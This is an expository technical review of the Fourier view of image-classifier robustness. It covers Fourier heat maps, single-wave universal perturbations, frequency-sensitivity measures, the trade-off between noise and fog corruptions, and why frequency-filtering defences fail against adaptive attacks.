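A row of four pixels with brightness 5, 2, 1 and 0 has an average of 2. Subtracting the average leaves 3, 0, −1 and −2, which is the sum of a broad wave (2, 1, −2, −1) that rises and falls once over the row and a fine wave (1, −1, 1, −1) that alternates from one pixel to the next. The discrete Fourier transform splits a row of any length into its average and waves like these, which add up to exactly the original row.

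In a square image with $N$ pixels per side, a wave has two frequencies: $i$, the number of cycles from top to bottom, and $j$, the number from left to right. If $i$ is zero, the stripes are vertical, and if neither is zero, they slant. For one colour channel with the value $x_{m,n}$ in row $m$ and column $n$, the transform is

$$\mathcal{F}(x)_{i,j}=\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_{m,n}\,\exp\!\big(-2\pi\sqrt{-1}\,(im+jn)/N\big).$$

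Each result is a complex number. Its absolute value gives the strength of the wave, and its angle, the phase, gives the position of the stripes. Since pixel values are real numbers, the results at $(i,j)$ and $(-i,-j)$ have the same strength and opposite phases, so together they describe a single wave.

Low-frequency waves have few cycles across the image and account for broad shading, such as a shadow or a clear sky, while high-frequency waves have many and account for sharp edges and fine texture. The finest possible wave alternates between neighbouring pixels, which makes 16 cycles across a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image and 112 across a 224-pixel ImageNet image. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies.

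### How to make a Fourier heat map

A Fourier heat map is a chart of a classifier's error rate under each of these waves. Yin and colleagues make it as follows.

1. Choose a frequency $(i,j)$ and build a striped pattern $U_{i,j}$ with an $\ell_2$ norm of 1. Its Fourier transform is zero everywhere except at $(i,j)$ and the mirror point $(-i,-j)$.
2. Multiply the pattern by a number $v$, the norm of the perturbation, which is the same for every frequency.
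3. Multiply it by a random sign $r$, either $+1$ or $-1$, drawn separately for each colour channel.
4. Add the result to the image, which gives $\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$.
5. Do this for many images and record the share that the classifier gets wrong.
6. Repeat for other frequencies and colour the point $(i,j)$ of the chart by its error rate, with the lowest frequency in the centre.

Flipping the sign swaps the light and dark stripes. The stripes are grey when all three channels get the same sign and coloured otherwise. The centre of the map represents zero frequency, where the perturbation shifts each channel uniformly and so brightens, darkens or tints the whole image.

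On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used $v=4$ and 1,000 random test images. On ImageNet they used $v=15.7$ and the whole validation set, but their main maps cover only the central $63\times63$ of the $224\times224$ frequencies, about 8%. A wave at the middle of the map's right edge has 31 cycles across the image, or about seven pixels per cycle, so the map leaves out the finest textures. Even this smaller region contains 1,985 different waves after allowing for mirror symmetry, and testing each on 50,000 images takes about 99 million classifications.

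### How strong the patterns are

The paper gives the strength of a pattern as an $\ell_2$ norm, but its amplitude, the most that it can change any colour value, follows by arithmetic. A wave with amplitude $a$ has the form $a\cos(2\pi(im+jn)/N+\varphi)$. The square of a cosine averages one half over the image, so the squared norm of the pattern is $a^2N^2/2$. Setting this equal to $v^2$ gives

$$a=\frac{\sqrt2\,v}{N}.$$

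The table compares the amplitudes with the usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets in adversarial tests.

| Dataset | Image width | Norm $v$ | Amplitude | Usual adversarial budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 4 | 45/255 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 224 | 15.7 | 25/255 | 4/255 |
| ImageNet | 224 | 24 | 39/255 | 4/255 |
| ImageNet | 224 | 40 | 64/255 | 4/255 |

The patterns in the main maps are therefore about six times as strong as the usual adversarial perturbation, and people can see them easily. The gap is wider in the $\ell_2$ norm, where a pattern of norm 4 in each of the three channels gives a total norm of 6.9, nearly 14 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

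These figures assume that $v$ is the norm in each colour channel. Yin and colleagues write that they perturb every channel independently, which suggests this reading but does not confirm it. If $v$ were the norm over all three channels, the amplitudes would be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt3$, about 26/255 for the CIFAR-10 maps and 15/255 for the main ImageNet maps. Both would still be more than three times the adversarial budgets.

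### Maps for four kinds of training

The standard CIFAR-10 model made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training each greatly reduced errors at higher frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues also found that the standard model was fragile outside the centre of the map, and that Gaussian augmentation helped at high frequencies and hurt at low ones.

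The ImageNet map for a network trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, had the largest area of low error around the centre. This network was therefore the most robust to perturbations at low and middle frequencies, but it had higher error than the standard model at some other frequencies.

A heat map shows total error, including mistakes the network would make without the stripes. This matters most near the centre, where the stripes cause few extra errors. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the standard model had an error of 3.7%, the one trained with Gaussian augmentation 6.3% and the adversarially trained one 12.8%. The adversarially trained model would therefore look worst at the centre of the map even if low-frequency stripes affected none of the three models.

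The same problem affects a follow-up test with noise that mixes several frequencies. For each colour channel, Yin and colleagues drew Gaussian noise, removed all frequencies outside a square of chosen width, and rescaled what was left to a norm of 8. They centred the square on either the lowest or the highest frequency. A low-frequency square of width three keeps only waves with at most one cycle in each direction, so the noise looks like broad smears of colour. The standard model made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two under this noise, but did far worse than both under high-frequency noise.

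The low-frequency result is good evidence of a real weakness in the model trained with Gaussian augmentation, because the standard model's clean error was 59% of the augmented model's and the noise widened the gap. It is weaker evidence about adversarial training, because the standard model's clean error was already less than a third of the adversarially trained model's. An error ratio below one half under low-frequency noise could therefore arise without any special sensitivity to low frequencies. The high-frequency result doesn't have this problem, since the augmented and adversarially trained models did better than the standard model despite their higher clean error.

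### One pattern that works on most images

Some waves reduce accuracy enough to serve as attacks. Yin and colleagues found that certain waves of norm 24 reduced ImageNet accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognise the objects. At norm 15.7, the worst waves reduced accuracy to below 30%, compared with 76% on clean images.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, independently made the same discovery, starting from the mathematics of convolution. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the image. If the image is a pure wave, the output is a wave of the same frequency, perhaps stronger, weaker or shifted, and this is exact if the filter wraps around at the image's edges. A stack of such layers with nothing nonlinear between them therefore never mixes frequencies. This means that some single wave, with a suitable weighting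 of the colour channels, changes the stack's output at least as much as any other input pattern of the same Euclidean norm.

Tsuzuku and Sato proved that this still holds with normalisation layers and skip connections. Layers that shrink the image mix a few frequencies together. The proof does not cover the nonlinear functions that real networks apply between layers, so the argument gives a reason to expect that single waves will be harmful but does not prove it.

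To test this, they made their own heat maps, with high frequencies in the centre, the reverse of Yin and colleagues' layout. They measured the fool ratio, the share of images on which the network changes its answer, whether or not the original answer was right. On CIFAR-10, the fool ratio ranged from 51% to 82% across four convolutional networks, using the worst frequency for each network and a maximum change of 10/255. Random noise with the same limit changed 5% to 8% of answers. A limit of 10/255 is only slightly above the one usually used for adversarial attacks, so a single wave can change most of a network's answers at well below the strength used in Yin and colleagues' maps.

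For ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato chose one wave and used it on every image and all four networks. The table gives fool ratios in percent.

| Perturbation | Limit | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10/255 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Single wave | 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Optimised universal perturbation | 10/255 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |
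| Random noise | 20/255 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| Single wave | 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a network misclassify many images. For each network, the table shows the best available optimised perturbation from earlier work, which adjusted every pixel using access to a trained network. The single wave was less effective, but an attacker can find it by choosing two whole numbers, $i$ and $j$, and needs to see only the network's output labels. The search is easier because the networks have similar sensitivity to neighbouring frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato attribute this to the small size of convolutional filters, which cannot respond strongly to one wave and weakly to another that is almost identical.

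Two comparisons suggest that the weakness is related to waves in particular. Changing one pixel by the full range of brightness had almost no effect on any network. On CIFAR-10, that change can be as large in the $\ell_2$ norm as a wave with an amplitude of 10/255, whose norm is about 0.9 per channel, so size does not explain the difference. Tsuzuku and Sato also trained a network without convolutions, in which every unit connects to every pixel, and in most cases it had no especially sensitive frequencies. This fits their theory, though such a network differs from a convolutional one in many other ways.

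Their ImageNet maps showed the most sensitivity to middle frequencies and less to the highest ones. This may be consistent with the finding that standard models are fragile at everything but the lowest frequencies, because Yin and colleagues' main ImageNet maps stop at 31 cycles out of a possible 112 and so do not show whether the highest frequencies are less harmful. Yin and colleagues did map the full range at norm 40, and found an error of at least 95% over a large area around the centre.

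### Between the average and the worst case

Like ImageNet-C, a Fourier heat map uses patterns fixed in advance, not chosen for each image. But anyone who has the map can pick out the most harmful frequency, which is a simple worst-case search. Averaging the map over all frequencies gives something like corruption robustness, with the waves as the corruptions. Taking its worst point gives the adversarial formula that Hendrycks and Dietterich printed, restricted to waves, in which the attacker must use the same perturbation on every image.

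To make this exact, fix the signs and call the $K$ patterns $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K$, each with total length $L$. Let $A_k$ be the accuracy under pattern $\delta_k$. Then

$$\frac1K\sum_k A_k\ \ge\ \min_k A_k\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_k\mathbf 1\{f(x+\delta_k)=y\}\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le L}\mathbf 1\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big].$$

The attacker gains freedom from left to right. It has no choice at first, then can choose one wave for the whole dataset, then a separate wave for each image, and finally any perturbation of the same length for each image. Accuracy therefore cannot rise at any step.

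A high error anywhere on the map therefore proves that the network is not adversarially robust at that norm, but low error everywhere is little evidence that it is robust, because other perturbations of the same norm can cause far more errors. The worst point on a map should be retested on new images. With 1,000 images, an error rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the highest of several hundred such estimates tends to be too high by chance.

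### What a heat map cannot show

The map shows the effect of each wave separately, but an attacker can combine waves. If a network's score for the correct label changes in proportion to the perturbation, and the network is equally sensitive to all 1,024 independent waves in a grey $32\times32$ image (counting two stripe positions for most frequencies), then an equal mixture of all the waves, each with its most harmful sign, can lower the score as much as a single wave with only $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or $1/32$, of the norm. For example, a mixture with a norm of 0.125 would have the same effect as a single wave with a norm of 4. Real networks are neither linear nor equally sensitive to every wave, but the calculation shows how a network could classify images correctly under every wave on the map and still fail against a much smaller mixture.

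In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained one CIFAR-10 network on images with the high frequencies removed and another with adversarial training. The networks' heat maps showed similar weak spots, with both sensitive to low-frequency waves, but their adversarial robustness was very different. Against twenty-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network classified 51.7% of images correctly and the other 0.05%.

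The error map also largely leaves out phase. At a given frequency, the stripes could start at any point in their cycle, but the random sign only switches them between two opposite positions. If a network fails when a dark stripe crosses an animal's eyes but succeeds when the stripe falls a few pixels lower, the map may miss it. Phase also matters in the photograph itself, because the way its waves line up determines where the edges are. The map doesn't measure how much a model depends on this information. According to *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* (2024), better-performing models depend more on phase information, though much less than people do.

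A map also holds for only one norm. If a network gets 80% of images wrong at norm 4, you can't tell from the map whether its error at norm 1 is already high or close to its clean error. At a very large norm, nearly every point is at the maximum and differences between frequencies disappear, as in the large area of 95% error at norm 40. Maps from different papers are comparable only if the norms match. Even then, the size of the change relative to the photograph can vary with frequency. Most photographs contain little energy at high frequencies, so a pattern of the same norm can slightly alter the existing shading at a low frequency but overwhelm the image's own content at a high one.

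A Fourier heat map is less informative if the network was trained on the same patterns. Vaish (2024), in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*, adds Fourier waves to training images and reports better robustness to common corruptions with almost no loss of clean accuracy. For a network trained this way, a good heat map would mostly confirm that the training worked. The network's accuracy on corruptions that do not resemble waves would be better evidence of general robustness.

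### Measuring frequency sensitivity with gradients and margins

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measure how a network responds to different frequencies without adding any pattern to the image. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, average it over the three colour channels, and take its Fourier transform. With suitable scaling, the transform preserves lengths and angles, so this is equivalent to differentiating the loss with respect to the strength of each wave.

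They then group the frequencies into rings around the centre. Let $\hat g_{i,j}$ be the transformed gradient and $\rho(i,j)$ the distance of a frequency from the centre, rounded to a whole number. The sensitivity to ring $k$ is

$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{\rho(i,j)=k}|\hat g_{i,j}|^2}{\sum_{\rho(i,j)\ge1}|\hat g_{i,j}|^2},$$

averaged over images. This is much cheaper than a heat map, since it needs one gradient per image instead of a separate test for every frequency.

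Krishnamachari and colleagues found that sensitivity depends on the training images, the training method and the network's design. Standard ImageNet models were generally most sensitive to middle frequencies, which agrees with Tsuzuku and Sato's maps. Standard CIFAR-10 models were most sensitive to high frequencies, and models trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photos, were most sensitive to low ones. A vision transformer responded mainly to middle and high frequencies, while Inception v3, a convolutional network, was more sensitive to low ones. Adversarial training shifted sensitivity towards low frequencies on every dataset they tested.

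Gaussian augmentation shifted $P_k$ only slightly, although it greatly improved the high-frequency results in Yin and colleagues' maps. One possible reason is that $P_k$ is a share of the total. If training on noise makes a network less sensitive to all frequencies by a similar factor, its errors will fall but the shares will stay about the same. For the same reason, $P_k$ cannot show whether one network is more robust than another.

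The method has other limitations. A gradient measures the response to a vanishingly small change, which may differ from the response to visible stripes, and gradient masking can distort this measurement. Averaging the colour channels first hides sensitivity to patterns that raise one colour and lower another. Larger rings also contain more frequencies, so a network equally sensitive to every wave would appear more sensitive to high frequencies.

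Krishnamachari and colleagues checked their measure against errors by adding single waves to test images. The standard CIFAR-10 model made most errors at middle and high frequencies and the SVHN model at low and middle ones, as expected from their gradients. They also trained networks with a penalty on the share of the gradient outside a chosen band. Networks pushed towards low or middle frequencies became most fragile to waves in that band. This is stronger evidence for the measure than its match with errors in the two existing networks, because changing the gradient also changed which frequencies caused the most errors.

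A third approach measures distance. As Krishnamachari and colleagues describe it, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2020) computed margins along the directions of the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosine waves. The margin is how far an image must move in a given direction before the network changes its answer. Along a single wave $d$ with a norm of 1, it is

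$$\min\{|t| : f(x+t\,d)\ne f(x)\}.$$

Margins give the smallest harmful strength for each image, so there is no need to choose a norm in advance. They are closely related to a heat map. If a network does not return to its original answer as the wave gets stronger, the share of images with a margin of at most $v$, counting both signs, is the share that either $+v\,d$ or $-v\,d$ would flip. A heat map with a random sign records somewhat fewer flips because it uses only one sign on each image.

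## What frequency explains about robustness, and where it fails

Adversarial training makes a CIFAR-10 classifier much better at recognising noisy and blurred images, but much worse at recognising images with heavy fog or very low contrast. Ford and colleagues compared an adversarially trained network with a standard one. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 82.8% under shot noise and from 51.1% to 80.2% under glass blur. Under the most severe contrast change, it fell from 85.7% to 55.3%, and under the most severe fog from 76.6% to 44.2%. Gaussian augmentation reduced accuracy on the same contrast change even further, to 19.4%, where random guessing would get 10%.

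The adversarially trained network was also less accurate on clean images, but this explains only a small part of the drop. It was 8 points behind the standard network under the mildest contrast change, about the same gap as on clean images, and 30 points behind under the most severe one.

### The spectra of photographs and corruptions

Yin and colleagues explain this pattern by arguing that adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation both make a network rely more on low frequencies. This reliance protects the network from corruptions that mainly alter high frequencies but leaves it more exposed to those that mainly alter low ones.

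"A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision" measured the spectrum of CIFAR-10 photographs by averaging the magnitude of each Fourier component, $\mathbb{E}\,|\mathcal{F}(X)_{i,j}|$, over the test images. For a corruption $C$, it took the same average for the change $C$ makes to each image, $\mathbb{E}\,|\mathcal{F}(C(X)-X)_{i,j}|$. The photographs had most of their energy at low frequencies, while the corruptions varied widely in which frequencies they changed.

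- Gaussian noise has the same energy at every frequency on average. It therefore contains far more high-frequency energy than a photograph does, relative to its total.
- Blur multiplies each wave in the photograph by a factor close to 1 at low frequencies and close to 0 at high ones. The broad shading survives and the fine detail disappears, so the change is mostly at high frequencies.
- Lowering the contrast moves every pixel part of the way towards the image's average colour. The change is a faint negative of the photograph and has the same spectrum, apart from the average itself, so most of its energy is at low frequencies.
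- Fog adds broad, cloudy variation in brightness, which is also mostly low-frequency.

Whether a corruption is labeled low-frequency or high-frequency depends on what is measured. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses Gaussian blur as its example of a low-frequency corruption. The label fits the blurred image, which retains mostly low frequencies. Yin and colleagues classify blur as a high-frequency corruption because they describe the change to the image.

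To put a number on each corruption, they computed the fraction of its energy at high frequencies,

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2},$$

and averaged it over all images and all five severities. Here $H$ is a high-pass filter that keeps a $27\times27$ square of the $32\times32$ frequencies, centred on the highest. A wave passes this filter only if it has at least three cycles in both directions. Noise with equal energy at every frequency would score $27^2/32^2$, or about 71%. One oddity of the square shape is that very fine stripes don't count as high-frequency if they are exactly vertical or horizontal.

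For each training method, Yin and colleagues then plotted each corruption's high-frequency fraction against the change in accuracy relative to the standard network, and fitted a straight line. The lines for adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation slope upwards. Both methods generally improved accuracy on corruptions with a large high-frequency fraction and reduced it on those with a small one.

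### Accuracy by corruption, with and without filters

If relying on low frequencies causes this trade-off, forcing a network to use only low frequencies should produce it without any noise or attacks in training. Yin and colleagues trained one network behind a low-pass filter that kept only waves with at most seven cycles in each direction. They trained another behind a high-pass filter that removed only waves with zero cycles in at least one direction, including the average brightness. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities.

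| Test images | Standard | Adversarially trained | Gaussian augmentation | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 92.3 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 68.8 | 83.1 | 60.0 | 36.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 47.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | 79.1 | 89.3 | 64.5 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 57.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 |
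| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 81.9 | 88.1 |

The low-pass filter reproduced the pattern, improving accuracy on noise and blur and reducing it on contrast and fog. It beat both training methods on blur, but on shot noise it gained only 7 points over the standard network, while Gaussian augmentation gained 25. A preference for low frequencies could therefore explain most of the improvement on blur, but training on noise must also improve robustness to noise in some other way.

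The high-pass filter reduced accuracy on every corruption in CIFAR-10-C, but by much more on noise and blur than on fog. On ImageNet, a similar filter raised accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast, but lowered it from 44.9% to 39.8% on Gaussian noise. Fog changes an image's average brightness, which the filter removes, and this may partly explain the gain on fog.

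The evidence on contrast is less consistent than the evidence on fog, where Ford and colleagues' results match the table's to within half a point for both networks. Their standard network averaged 92.2% on contrast, about ten points more than the one in the table, while the adversarially trained networks scored 77.0% in both papers. In the table, the adversarially trained network loses 10 points between clean and low-contrast images and the standard one loses 14, so by this comparison adversarial training did not make the network more sensitive to contrast.

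Some corruptions also don't follow the general trend. Gaussian augmentation lowered accuracy on motion blur from 80.8% to 77.2% but raised it on glass blur and Gaussian blur.

Not every training method trades robustness at one end of the frequency spectrum for robustness at the other. A network trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, scored 94.6% on fog, 95.3% on contrast and 78.3% on shot noise, all higher than the standard network. It did better on 14 of the 15 corruptions, even though Yin and colleagues had removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. They suggest that more varied training images can reduce the trade-off.

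### Changing the frequencies in a network's gradient

Filtering changes the images as well as the frequencies the network relies on. In *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, Chan, Ong and Tan (2022) left the images unchanged and altered the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels, which they call the Jacobian. If most of the Jacobian's energy is at low frequencies, small changes at those frequencies affect the loss most.

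Their method, Jacobian frequency regularisation, takes the Fourier transform of this gradient for each colour channel and averages the three sets of strengths. For a single row of strengths $M_1,\dots,M_l$, ordered from the lowest frequency to the highest, the low-frequency bias is

$$\mathcal{B}_{\mathrm{low}}=\prod_{i=1}^{l}M_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where the exponents $\alpha_i$ fall in equal steps from 1 to −1. With four frequencies, for example, this is $M_1M_2^{1/3}/(M_3^{1/3}M_4)$. Strong low frequencies raise it and strong high frequencies lower it. Because the exponents add up to zero, doubling the whole gradient makes no difference. For an image, Chan and colleagues add up this quantity over all rows and columns of the spectrum. They then train the network to minimise

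$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}-\lambda\log\mathcal{B}_{\mathrm{low}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the gradient towards low frequencies and a negative one pushes it towards high ones.

They applied this both to standard training and to adversarial training with FGSM, the single-step attack. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent.

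| Test images | Standard | Standard, pushed low | FGSM, pushed high | FGSM | FGSM, pushed low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.1 | 93.1 | 83.2 | 84.8 | 79.9 |
| Fog | 86.2 | 86.6 | 67.2 | 63.0 | 56.6 |
| Contrast | 75.1 | 73.5 | 50.9 | 44.1 | 42.0 |
| Impulse noise | 56.5 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 64.5 | 71.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 48.7 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 69.4 | 76.6 |

With standard training, the push towards low frequencies improved accuracy on 14 of 19 corruptions without reducing accuracy on clean images. The trade-off was mild, with a small loss on contrast and none on fog. It was much clearer among the FGSM-trained networks, where shifting the gradient towards low or high frequencies improved accuracy at one end of the spectrum and reduced it at the other. The most convincing case is the network pushed towards high frequencies, which was slightly less accurate than the plain FGSM network on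 clean images but more accurate on fog and contrast. Better recognition in general therefore cannot explain its advantage.

The results were different under adversarial attack. Against PGD with a budget of 8/255, the standard network and the one pushed towards low frequencies both had 0% accuracy. The network trained with FGSM alone had 0.01%. Adding the regularisation to FGSM training raised accuracy to 46.3%, close to the 49.6% from adversarial training with PGD. Chan and colleagues report that the gain persisted under AutoAttack.

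The network trained with plain FGSM classified 85.1% of images correctly under the FGSM attack but almost none under PGD, so it had learned to resist only a single-step attack. GradAlign, which was designed to prevent this failure by keeping gradients consistent near each image, reached 47.0% without targeting any frequency. Jacobian frequency regularisation may have worked mainly by preventing the same failure, so its success does not show that low frequencies made the network secure. Its results were also unreliable on SVHN, the house-number dataset, where PGD accuracy averaged 19.6% with a standard deviation of 16.3 points across runs.

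### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If frequency alone determined how robustness transfers, training on noise with the same spectrum as fog should help with fog. Yin and colleagues tested this with what they called fog noise,

$$\sum_{i,j}g_{i,j}\,U_{i,j},\qquad g_{i,j}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2),$$

where $U_{i,j}$ is the striped pattern at frequency $(i,j)$. They set each $\sigma_{i,j}$ so that the noise would typically be as strong at that frequency as fog is. They then trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with this noise added and tested it on real benchmark fog.

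| Fog severity | Standard training (%) | Training on fog noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 87.3 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 81.2 |
| 4 | 90.7 | 71.8 |
| 5 | 74.3 | 46.3 |

Training on fog noise made the network less accurate on fog at every severity. Its accuracy fell by 45 points from the mildest fog to the most severe, compared with 22 for the standard network, so a general loss of accuracy doesn't fully explain the result. Its Fourier heat map showed that the training had made it more robust to the low-frequency patterns in the noise, but this robustness did not carry over to fog.

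Frequency fails to fully explain robustness, probably mainly because a spectrum records the strength of each wave but not how the waves line up. For example, a single bright pixel on a black background has equal strength at every frequency, and so does Gaussian noise on average. A network could learn to ignore faint noise all over an image and still fail when one pixel turns white.

Fog noise matches the spectrum of fog but lacks its structure. The waves in fog combine into clouds that brighten the scene, whereas in fog noise they combine at random and are as likely to darken a region as to brighten it. Fog also lowers the photograph's contrast, so part of the change depends on the photograph, while the noise is independent of it.

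Yin and colleagues suggest that the training did harm, instead of simply failing to help, because low frequencies carry most of the information in photographs and are therefore harder to ignore. A network can discard much of the fine detail in a photograph and still recognise the object, but it cannot discard the broad shapes and shading as easily. In their ImageNet experiments, accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones. Still, networks trained and tested on severely high-pass filtered images reached 50% accuracy using detail that people can hardly see.

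### The frequencies that attacks use

Adversarial perturbations can contain substantial low-frequency energy, although several early defences assumed that they consist mainly of high frequencies. Yin and colleagues tested this assumption by running PGD on the CIFAR-10 test images and averaging the spectra of the successful perturbations. Against the standard network, the perturbations were spread about evenly over all frequencies, so they had much more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Against the adversarially trained network, they shifted to low frequencies and had a spectrum similar to that of photographs.

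The shift likely occurs because PGD follows the network's gradient, so it concentrates its limited perturbation on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. Huang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network makes little use of high frequencies. When they kept only the central $16\times16$ frequencies of clean CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy fell from 82.0% to 78.6%, while a standard network's fell from 94.4% to 46.7%. Changing the high frequencies would therefore do little to fool the adversarially trained network.

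Huang and colleagues also split each perturbation into low- and high-frequency parts and tested them separately. Against standard networks, the high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, but the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The networks' heat maps differed similarly, and the Tiny ImageNet network was much more sensitive to low-frequency waves.

The frequencies that adversarial perturbations use also depend on the type of network. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, found that attacks on convolutional networks depend mainly on middle and high frequencies, while attacks on vision transformers depend mainly on low and middle ones. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that perturbations against a standard ImageNet transformer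 had less high-frequency energy than those against a standard CIFAR-10 model. Adversarial perturbations in general are not confined to one part of the spectrum, and an attacker who knows about a defence can choose a different part.

### Why compression does not stop an attacker

JPEG compression discards some of an image's fine detail, so it can remove part of an adversarial perturbation that was computed without accounting for compression. Chen and colleagues tested a similar approach, using a low-pass filter. They attacked standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, then filtered the attacked images before classifying them. Without the filter, accuracy was 0%. As they removed more of the high frequencies, accuracy rose to a peak of around 40%, then fell as the images became too blurred to recognise. They conclude that filtering can effectively reduce a network's vulnerability.

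This conclusion holds only if the attacker does not know about the filter. If $P$ is a low-pass filter and $f$ is the network, the defended classifier outputs $f(P(x+\delta))$. An attacker can choose a perturbation made up only of frequencies that the filter keeps, so that $P\delta=\delta$ and the whole perturbation reaches the network. PGD finds such perturbations automatically if it computes its gradient through the filter, because that gradient contains only frequencies that the filter keeps.

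Removing frequencies leaves the attacker fewer to combine, but the benefit can be small. For the idealised network from the previous section, a mixture of all 1,024 waves needs only $1/32$ of the norm of a single wave to have the same effect. A filter that keeps the lowest $15\times15$ frequencies leaves 225 waves, and a mixture of these needs $1/\sqrt{225}$, or $1/15$. Removing 78% of the frequencies therefore only about doubles the perturbation norm the attacker needs.

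Yin and colleagues expected, based on their heat map of the standard network, that an attacker could easily find errors in whatever frequencies compression leaves behind. A result from Huang and colleagues supports this. They trained a network only on low-pass filtered images, and it had almost no accuracy under PGD. The perturbations against it were mostly at the frequencies it had learned to use.

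JPEG differs from a simple filter because it rounds numbers, and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. This can cause gradient masking, but an attacker can get around it by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Ford and colleagues also tested JPEG compression, among other failed defences, on Gaussian noise and found no improvement from it.

### Frequency bias across many networks

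The experiments described so far compare a few networks at a time. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) tested 48 ImageNet networks that all used the ResNet-50 architecture but were trained with different methods, so the architecture could not cause any differences in robustness.

Low-frequency bias is a network's accuracy on low-pass filtered images divided by its accuracy on clean ones, averaged over four filter strengths. High-frequency bias is the same ratio for high-pass filtered images. Shape bias is the fraction of correct answers that match the shape in images where shape and texture conflict, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. People choose the shape about 96% of the time, and the ordinary ResNet-50 21%.

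Across all 48 networks, a stronger low-frequency bias correlated with higher adversarial robustness but had no meaningful correlation with corruption robustness. Networks with a stronger high-frequency bias tended to be less robust to adversarial attacks but, to Gavrikov and Keuper's surprise, more robust to corruptions. The increase in corruption robustness levelled off quickly, and even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias recognised only 9% of high-pass filtered images on average. Shape bias did not predict corruption robustness.

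The correlations also differed between groups of networks. A stronger low-frequency bias was associated with somewhat better corruption robustness among networks without adversarial training, but with worse corruption robustness among adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained networks shared nearly all their training settings apart from the attack, so their pattern may not hold more widely.

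*Suppress and Diversify* cites this study as evidence that several assumptions about such biases do not hold. The study is strong evidence against the idea that low-frequency bias makes a network more robust in general, but much weaker evidence against the trade-off between noise and fog, because Gavrikov and Keuper averaged over many corruptions and a set of naturally difficult photographs. If a low-frequency bias helps with noise and hurts with fog, the two effects could cancel in the average and leave no correlation. A separate correlation for each corruption would test the trade-off more directly.

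Researchers still try to improve corruption robustness with training methods based on frequency. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to have similar internal features for an image and its low-pass filtered copy, and report better accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with no loss on clean images. *FastDINOv2* (2025) uses a frequency-based training schedule for DINOv2, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images. Its heat map shows lower error at many frequencies, especially low to middle ones, but higher error at some middle to high ones.

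### A direct test with brain-guided networks

Frequency bias and adversarial robustness could be correlated because the bias makes networks robust, or because some other change produces both. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They began with convolutional networks that earlier work had trained to match brain scans of people looking at images. Networks matched to later stages of the human visual system had been more adversarially robust than those matched to earlier stages.

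One study estimated which frequencies different networks relied on from the spectrum of PGD perturbations against them. Networks that relied more on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image tended to be more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.98 for the band from 28 to 56 cycles, which earlier research had found to be critical for human object recognition. Networks that relied more on the highest band, from 56 to 112 cycles, tended to be less robust, with a correlation of −0.81.

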